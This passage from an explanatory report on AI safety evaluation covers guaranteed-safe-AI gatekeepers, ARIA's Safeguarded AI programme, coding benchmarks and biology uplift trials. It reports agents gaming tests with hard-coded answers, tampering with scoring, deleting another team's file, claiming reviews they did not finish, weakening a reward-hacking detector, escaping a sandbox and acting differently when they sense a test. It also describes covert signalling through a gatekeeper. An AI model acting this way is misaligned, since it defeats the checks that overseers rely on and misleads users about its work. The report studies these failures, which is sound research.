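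Defenders answered that proving narrower facts would be enough. Omohundro commented that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would establish only that no AI system could make the machine produce anything else. The 2023 paper, he said, had never proposed deciding automatically which sequences are safe. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested a different check in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a verifier could model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell membrane. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect people, and the verifier doesn't need to simulate a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too. Ammann acknowledged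 that building a full defence on this check is beyond current capabilities.

The critics had not simply misread the proposal. "Provably safe for humans" is a much broader claim than "on the approved list". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains both kinds of claim. One passage describes synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and another describes an AI agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the broad claim and doesn't affect a proof about a list. But each of the narrower facts leaves some dangerous orders possible:

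| What the proof establishes | A dangerous order that could pass |
|---|---|
| The machine can't make any pathogen on a list | A new pathogen, or an altered version of a listed one |
| The machine makes only approved sequences | A sequence the board misjudged, or harmless pieces that a customer joins into something dangerous |
| A virus with this sequence can't enter human cells | A gene for a toxin, or a virus that attacks crops |

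The approved list comes closest to the property that matters. If the board judges well and considers how pieces might be combined, the machine won't help to make a pathogen, however capable the AI system placing the order is. But the biological judgement comes entirely from the board, and the proof establishes only that nobody can bypass the board's decisions. The list would also slow research, because researchers often order sequences that nobody has made before and would have to wait for approval. The guarantee covers only machines that have the lock, so someone with an older synthesiser could ignore the list.

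### Four layers between a wish and the world

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used testing tool for Python programs, distinguishes four layers in formal verification. Properties are things that should always or never be true, a specification describes what the system should do, an implementation does it, and reality is what people ultimately care about. Each step from one layer to the next can fail. For the warehouse robot, the property is that it never hits anyone, and the specification is that it brakes when somebody is within 2 metres. But the program might measure distance from the robot's centre rather than its bumper, and the real floor might be too wet for the robot to stop in time.

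Dickson gave a real example of the last step. Engineers had verified software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered faults in the program, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify, and that simplifying the arithmetic makes the results irrelevant. For example, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic calculates (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 as 1. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, the result is 0, because the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16. A proof that a program's output is always positive could therefore be correct in exact arithmetic but false for the program as it runs.

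Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone who doubted that an AI system was safe must now be convinced that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

The calculation above partly supports this objection, because doubt about the model can easily outweigh the proved risk. But an explicit model separates the question of whether the assumptions are right from the question of whether safety follows from them. Threat modelling has to answer both, and a proof can settle the second.

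### Systems designed for verification

Ammann largely agreed that large models are intractable to verify, but answered that guaranteed safe AI doesn't involve verifying them. The AI system can reason in any way, but it has to submit its proposed action to a gatekeeper with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper only checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. If a fault in the AI system's arithmetic leads to a bad proposal, the system still can't produce a valid proof that the proposal is safe.

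Omohundro added that engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove, instead of trying to verify whatever system they are given. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that simplify the physics enough to give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for the same approach. No fixed formal system can certify all acceptable behaviour above a certain complexity, but a verifier can require a separate proof for each instance. It must then refuse any action that lacks a proof, even an acceptable one, as the Linux kernel's verifier does.

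A good design also allows short proofs about long periods. Suppose a controller halves the error x in a machine's temperature every second, and the machine is in danger only if the error exceeds 1 degree in either direction. Let V = x². Each second, V falls to a quarter of its previous value, so it never grows. An error that starts within 1 degree therefore stays within 1 degree forever, and proving this requires no simulation. V is a Lyapunov function, which certifies stability. Such a function is hard to find for a complicated machine, but AI can search for one and a small trusted program can check the result.

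Another design pairs an advanced controller with a simple, trusted backup. In the version Ammann's reply describes, the verifier doesn't need to prove that the advanced controller is safe. Before each step, the verifier checks whether the backup could still return the system to safety afterwards, and if not, the backup takes over. In the warehouse, the advanced controller could plan any route as long as plain braking would still prevent a collision. The verifier has to check only a couple of steps ahead.

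Under these designs, an AI system could still work against its users. If many solutions meet the specification, the system could choose among them in a way that sends a hidden message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This requires a strong specification, like those that DafnyCert certifies. But most practical tasks, such as planning a delivery route or designing a drug, have many acceptable answers. One commenter asked how much economically valuable work would qualify, and another pointed out that the system could also send signals through its response time.

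### Disputes about principle and about cost

Floating-point numbers and the size of neural networks mainly add to the work of verification. Verifiers can model rounding exactly, but this makes the proofs harder. Even ordinary software has taken a lot of work to verify. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British research agency, verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI has since greatly reduced the work that proofs take, as Claude's eleven-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

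Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but considered the world model and the specification harder, and argued that AI able to produce them would arrive too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models that human experts then audit. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve this disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

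No proof can establish that its own world model is true or that its specification covers everything people mean by harm. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes the point about specifications for a related proposal, in which AI agents attach certificates to consequential actions, and leaves it to governance to ensure that the certified rules reflect safety, law and ethics. Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world and that this one at least makes them explicit. Stating the assumptions is worthwhile, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

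Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, and suggest allowing for everything a person might do. This works for the warehouse robot, because a speed limit rules out most dangers, but not for a chatbot. A user might do something terrible with almost anything a chatbot says, so a verifier that allowed for every possible use would have to block nearly every answer. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains.

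Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow that people could read or check those models, because the only accurate one might be spread across the AI system's billions of parameters.

Hatfield-Dodds remained unconvinced by the replies, arguing that advocates limit the approach to well-understood areas when they defend its feasibility but appeal to the dangers of general AI when they explain its importance. Hatfield-Dodds also called runtime monitoring pointless if one really has a guarantee. The complaint about the word "guarantee" is fair, but a monitor is useful because the world model may be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds ended by calling the proposal "vaporware" and asking for a demonstration. Another commenter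 answered that the idea was still new and that projects funded by ARIA would test it.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's central idea was the gatekeeper, which ARIA defined as a system with a world model, safety specifications and AI components that propose plans and generate verifiable guarantees. ARIA wanted to demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through them.

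In 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the AI the programme needed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive without special funding. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

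ARIA later dropped a second round of projects that would have applied the approach to physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one. By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director and set out the new aims in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The thesis describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before, and gives priority to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

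ARIA has so far produced mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. In an applied project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA says the team is still building and testing its AI tools with industrial partners.

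The 2026 call offers £20 million, mainly for teams that will use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing the software and proving it correct, and a separate team then spends a week trying to break it. The builders then review that team's report and choose the next target. ARIA gives three reasons for hiring attackers to test proven software: the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit real attacks, and the hardware and software that the proof relies on may not behave as assumed. According to ARIA's funding page, the selection of teams had still not been announced in December 2026.

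Cybersecurity needs a much smaller world model than biology or traffic. ARIA limits its claim to attacks that work by sending data to a program, and argues that if a proof confines the program to its specified behaviour, such attackers have no vulnerabilities left to find. These attacks account for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. The rest involve methods such as phishing and other deception, or tampering with software before it reaches users.

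## Test suites as a measure of good code

Most code that AI models write comes with no proof or formal specification, and developers judge it mainly by running tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and a test suite is a collection of tests. Running a suite needs no human attention, often takes only seconds or minutes, and normally gives the same result every time. AI developers therefore use test suites to compare and train models.

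### Tests as benchmark and reward

SWE-bench Verified is a widely cited coding benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a set of changes to the code, called a patch. The benchmark then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed because of the problem must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

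In reinforcement learning, the same check becomes a reward. The model attempts a task many times, software runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Developers build these training environments from real software projects (Gui 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*) and treat a passing test suite as the sign that the model has solved the task. This assumes that code that passes the tests also does its job.

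Suppose a function should return the median of a list, which is the middle number in order of size, or the average of the middle two. The tests use the lists 3, 1, 2 and 4, 8 and 5. This function passes all three:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if numbers == [4, 8]: return 6
    if numbers == [5]: return 5
    return 0
```

The function returns 0 for any other list but still earns full marks, so training would reinforce it as strongly as a genuine solution. Adding visible tests doesn't help much, because the function can pass each one with another hard-coded line. One agent's program in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contained a 2,900-line table of memorised test cases. The benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. Every leading model tested did almost perfectly on the visible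 tests but systematically failed hidden ones that simulated real use. Some of the failures were ordinary bugs rather than tricks. A test suite is a specification by example, and it usually permits even more wrong programs than a weak formal specification does.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI found a task in the original SWE-bench whose hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI hired programmers to screen out such tasks and released the result as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It retired that version in February 2026, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI later reported similar flaws in another coding benchmark. Some of its tests were too strict because programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change rather than to accept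 every valid solution.

### Code that passes and code that people would merge

Code that passes its tests without cheating may still not be good enough to use. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined this twice. In the first comparison (METR, 2025), an agent built on one model attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects without access to the tests. METR staff then judged whether the resulting code could be merged (added to the project's main code) without substantial further work. The code passed the tests in 38 per cent of cases, but none of it was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

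The tasks were large: human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average. For the second comparison, METR (2026) used smaller tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recruited maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody told them which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

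METR treated that figure, 68 per cent, as a perfect score. If maintainers would merge a model's patches in 34 per cent of tasks, for example, the model scores 34/68, or 50 per cent. With this adjustment, models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 68 per cent figure was estimated from 47 patches and could easily be 13 points too high or too low, which METR's error margins don't include. But the gap appeared in all three projects.

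The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The patch did not solve the reported problem, or contained a bug.
- It broke other parts of the program.
- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Better test scores did not always mean more usable code. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of tasks with a mergeable patch hardly rose. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, but still could not be merged, only because of their quality.

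METR also estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person needs to do the task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. The estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length.

This doesn't prove that the models couldn't write mergeable code. They had one attempt each, while a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the patch. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The models are also more than a year old. A newer test, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), grades code against criteria that maintainers wrote, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets no marks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent. These scores are averages of partial marks on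 deliberately difficult tasks, not shares of mergeable patches, and Cognition sells its own coding agent. Still, they suggest that the strongest models could improve a lot by maintainers' standards.

### Marks without the work

A model can also pass the tests by looking up the solution. Many benchmark tasks come from public projects that have already fixed the problem, so the solution may be online or even in the files the model receives. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, and points out that an agent fixing a new bug could not look up the fix. A score that depends on such lookups is weak evidence of how well the agent would do real work.

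Gui tested whether the habit persists on unseen problems, in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it. Models typically searched the project's history first, then less obvious places, including where hidden tests might be. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, since training would reinforce a search that sometimes earned a reward, but the behaviour alone doesn't show where it came from.

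The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures cheating in ordinary tasks more broadly. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

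The rates differ enormously. Some of those below come from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
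| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating at this level is not inevitable in a capable model. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training, which makes the low rates more credible. But the rates cover only 25 scenarios, and a model may behave differently in others.

### Reports of work that agents did not do

People who don't run tests often rely on the agent's own report, which is another proxy for good work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which compares such reports with the record of what the agent did. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to look for security faults in a billing service or check mathematical proofs. All the files fit in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as opened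 if the agent had received at least one line unique to that file.

| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It skipped files and disclosed this | 152 | 13.3% |
| It skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents skipped files in about two-thirds of the 1,140 runs, and in 80.4 per cent of those runs the user would not have learned of it. Each collection contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

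The check for skipped files is mechanical and needs no assumption about intent. Deciding whether a report claims completeness requires judgement, which Smyth and colleagues left to another language model. The check counts every opened file as reviewed, so the true share of incomplete reviews is probably higher.

Severe cases seem much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in about 2 per cent. One agent said it had converted a project's tests to a new format, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. The 2 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the OverclaimBench figure, which counts any undisclosed gap in tasks where skipping files is tempting. Two per cent is still a lot if people rely on the reports without checking them.

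Asking an agent about its behavior afterwards is not a reliable way to catch cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models examined attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the testers later asked about it, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

### How cheating can spread to other behaviour

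Reward hacking can cause problems beyond bad code. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also began to misbehave in other ways.

The researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, such as ending a program early with a signal that means success. They then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely in tests to deceive, cooperate with imagined attackers and commit sabotage, although nobody had rewarded it for these. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool 12 per cent of the time.

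Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. This last measure, called inoculation prompting, cut misbehaviour other than cheating by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated on almost every task. It probably works because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules, whereas training a model that cheats against its trainers' evident wishes also reinforces a general trait of acting against them.

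Anthropic taught the model the tricks and chose tasks on which they worked, so the experiment shows that such a spread is possible but not how often it happens. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that again found more serious misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat in training. Developers therefore have a reason to care about faulty tests in training even if users never see the resulting code. But inoculation prompting doesn't repair the tests, so a model trained with it may still write code like the median function above.

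### Evaluation awareness

All of these rates come from tests, and a model may recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This awareness may appear in the model's text or only in its internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. An aware model can still be invariant, and its test results then remain informative.

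*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude models on a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
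| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line barely affected the older model's cheating but cut the newer model's by about four-fifths. The results suggest that Fable 5.2 cheats less than its predecessor in this task, and that its cheating depends much more on whether it thinks somebody is measuring its behaviour.

peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and withdrew an earlier title that described the model as paranoid. The work tested only one environment, where Fable 5.2 was known to cheat, and only one line, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. The line is also unlike anything a normal user would write. It states that this is a test and implies that conduct matters more than the score, so some of the drop could come from the model understanding the task better.

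A falling rate of cheating in tests therefore has two readings. Developers may have made the model more honest, or the model may have become better at recognising tests and may behave well mainly there. Three invented models show why the measured rate can't tell these apart:

| Model | Share of tests it recognises | Cheating in recognised tests | Cheating otherwise | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
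| Old | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New, more honest | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| New, more sensitive to tests | 80% | 5% | 30% | 10% |

For the last model, the measured rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent. In real use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, it would cheat as often as the old one. Varying the cues, as peralice did, can reveal the difference. But the condition without the line still differs from real use, because the model may suspect a test anyway.

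Anthropic reported that 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about which way those choices went or how much they changed the results. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to correct the reported rates of misbehaviour.

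The results for Fable 5.2 also show how much depends on the choice of tests. On a larger benchmark that peralice helped to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, whereas Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1 per cent for both. In a separate coding task without an obvious trap, Fable 5.2 exploited weaknesses in the scoring. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the real change is in how it responds to recognisable traps.

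### Hidden tests, better environments and reviewers

Hidden tests catch the median function above, because its author can't write special cases for unknown inputs. They are worse at finding rare faults. A program that fails on 1 per cent of realistic inputs has an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) of passing 20 tests with randomly chosen inputs. Hidden tests also don't measure whether code is readable. If they check requirements that the task never stated, as in OpenAI's example, they penalise honest solutions. If guessing those requirements gives a model the best chance of a reward, the model is again learning about the tests instead of the task.

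Developers can also remove leaked answers from the training environment. Searching for them then earns no reward, so training should not create the habit. But Gui's results show that models that already have the habit keep trying, and a capable agent may just look for answers elsewhere. According to InternetUA, the OpenAI agents that broke out of their sandbox in July 2026 were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

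Telling models not to cheat has a similar limit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the methods shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. The instructions seemed to backfire for four models, but that may be chance because each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

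Reading every run is slow, so testers increasingly use language models as graders. These can detect cheating that no fixed rule describes, but they also miss some cheating and flag some honest runs. UK AISI, the institute behind the British cybersecurity tests, uses a model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions. It has revised this grader several times to reduce false alarms, and still treats its figures as lower bounds because the grader may miss cases. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported. This removes false alarms from the figures, but it can't find cases that the grader never flagged.

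People can be fooled in the same way. When peralice skimmed the runs of Fable 5.2 that graders had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the graders seemed to be wrong. But the graders were right, because the numbers in the code differed from those the model had described. Graders that see only an agent's report are therefore much weaker than graders that can compare it with the code. If developers use a grader's verdict as a training reward, the grader becomes one more proxy that models can exploit, and they may learn to hide shortcuts in their reasoning.

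Human experts come closest to judging what people want from code, but they are expensive and inconsistent, as the maintainers showed by rejecting a third of the human patches. Reviewing a random sample makes the cost manageable. If 2 per cent of sessions contain a serious false report, a reviewer who checks 50 sessions and recognises every such report has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of finding at least one. A sample that size gives a rough estimate of how common the problem is, but most of the false reports will be in sessions nobody reads.

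Ganhotra proposes that every public benchmark leaderboard should come with an audit trail. Its publishers would have to disclose audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, and their checks for leaked answers. They would also have to report a second score based only on the tasks that pass this scrutiny.

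## Biology tests and laboratory trials

With coding tests, developers mainly worry that a model looks better than it is. With tests for dangerous abilities, the costlier error is a model that looks weaker than it is, because its developer may then release it with too few safeguards. In biology, the property that matters is whether a model makes it materially easier for someone to cause harm. The cheap capability evaluation is a list of questions with an answer key, which software can mark in minutes. A high score points to danger only if a chain of linking assumptions holds:

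| Link | What must be true | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model knows the relevant biology | Question-and-answer tests |
| Usable advice | A user can get that knowledge out of the model and notice its mistakes | Tests of people working with the model |
| Practical skill | The user can carry out the advice by hand | Laboratory trials |
| Access | The user can get materials, equipment and a place to work | Nothing about the model; depends on suppliers |
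| Intent | The user wants to cause harm | Nothing about the model; depends on the user |

Even a model with perfect knowledge may change little. Suppose 50 people have the skill, access and intent for some project. If 45 of them already know how to do it, the model can add at most 5 successes, and if only 5 know how, it can add up to 45, although its test score is the same in both cases.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

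The best-known expert-level test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. A random guess is right about once in 16 tries when there are four statements, and less often when there are more.

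Expert virologists averaged 22.2 per cent on the test, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The leading model of the time outscored 94 per cent of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

Stronger models have appeared since that result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the Beam model among the highest-performing models on the 107 questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent. The report cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

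### What low and high scores can establish

If a danger requires several capabilities, a test can rule it out by showing that the model lacks one of them. Failure on an easy test is good evidence of this, because a model that can't answer questions any attacker would have to get right can't be the source of that knowledge.

A model's failure on a hard test is much less reassuring. Virologists do laboratory work for a living and still get more than three-quarters of these questions wrong, so a model with the same score might be as useful to a beginner as a virologist.

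To rule out a danger, a low score also has to reflect the best the model can do. Getting less out of a model than it can do is called under-elicitation. The model may have refused, or the testers may have written poor prompts or withheld tools that a real user would have. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a refusal scored 0, so a model that knew the answer but declined to give it would have appeared not to know it. A model that recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness, could also hold back on purpose. Testers therefore need to remove the model's safeguards, give it tools and try many ways of asking.

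Passing a hard test doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because the later steps toward harm can still fail. It only removes one reason for confidence that the model is safe. Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4. The model's *System card* (2025) explains that the company released it with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help. This decision didn't require Anthropic to show that the model was dangerous.

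This reasoning stops being useful once models pass all the easy tests. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that this 2026 model saturated many of the company's concrete evaluations, scoring too high for them to reveal much about its limits. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less weight on fixed pass marks and more on an overall assessment of risk.

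### Novices answering questions with AI

Zhang and colleagues tested the second link by giving novices access to several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with ordinary web search and 27.7 per cent with the models, more than the experts scored. Only ten people answered the question-and-answer tests, though each did so both with and without AI. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

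The novices' results also showed how much under-elicitation can matter. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2 per cent, but novices who used models scored 25.3 per cent, often giving wrong answers when they had access to the right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, assisted novices did better than the best model alone, scoring 27.8 per cent against 21.1 per cent. However, some participants had found those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

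All of this happened on computers. A novice who can pick the true statements about an experiment may still be unable to perform it.

### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Before 2026, there was little public evidence on practical skill. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a controlled trial with people for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders marked the plans against a rubric, but the trial did not test participants' practical skill.

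*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before they were assigned to a group.

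Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

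The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent). In the table, a ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference:

| Outcome | Difference in success rate with AI (percentage points) | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
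|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success was significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

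Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This analysis is more sensitive than counting finished tasks, and it is a reason to think the models helped a little.

The models helped much less in the laboratory than their question-and-answer scores would suggest, although the two studies used largely the same models. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices have trouble noticing such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Some of the shortfall may again be under-elicitation, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier users were not clearly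 more successful at growing cells, so using the models more might not have helped.

### What the trial could have missed

The interval for the trial's main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much easier set of tasks. They expected 18.8 per cent of people to finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted lower rates of 12 and 27 per cent, which were still far too high. With so few successes, the trial had much less power to detect an effect:

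| True effect of AI on the odds of finishing | Completion rate with AI, if it is 6.6% without | Chance that the trial would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | about 12% | 36% |
| Tripled | about 17% | 73% |

If AI really doubled the odds, a trial like this would fail to detect it nearly two times in three. By the standard formula, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly 440 people per group, almost six times as many as took part.

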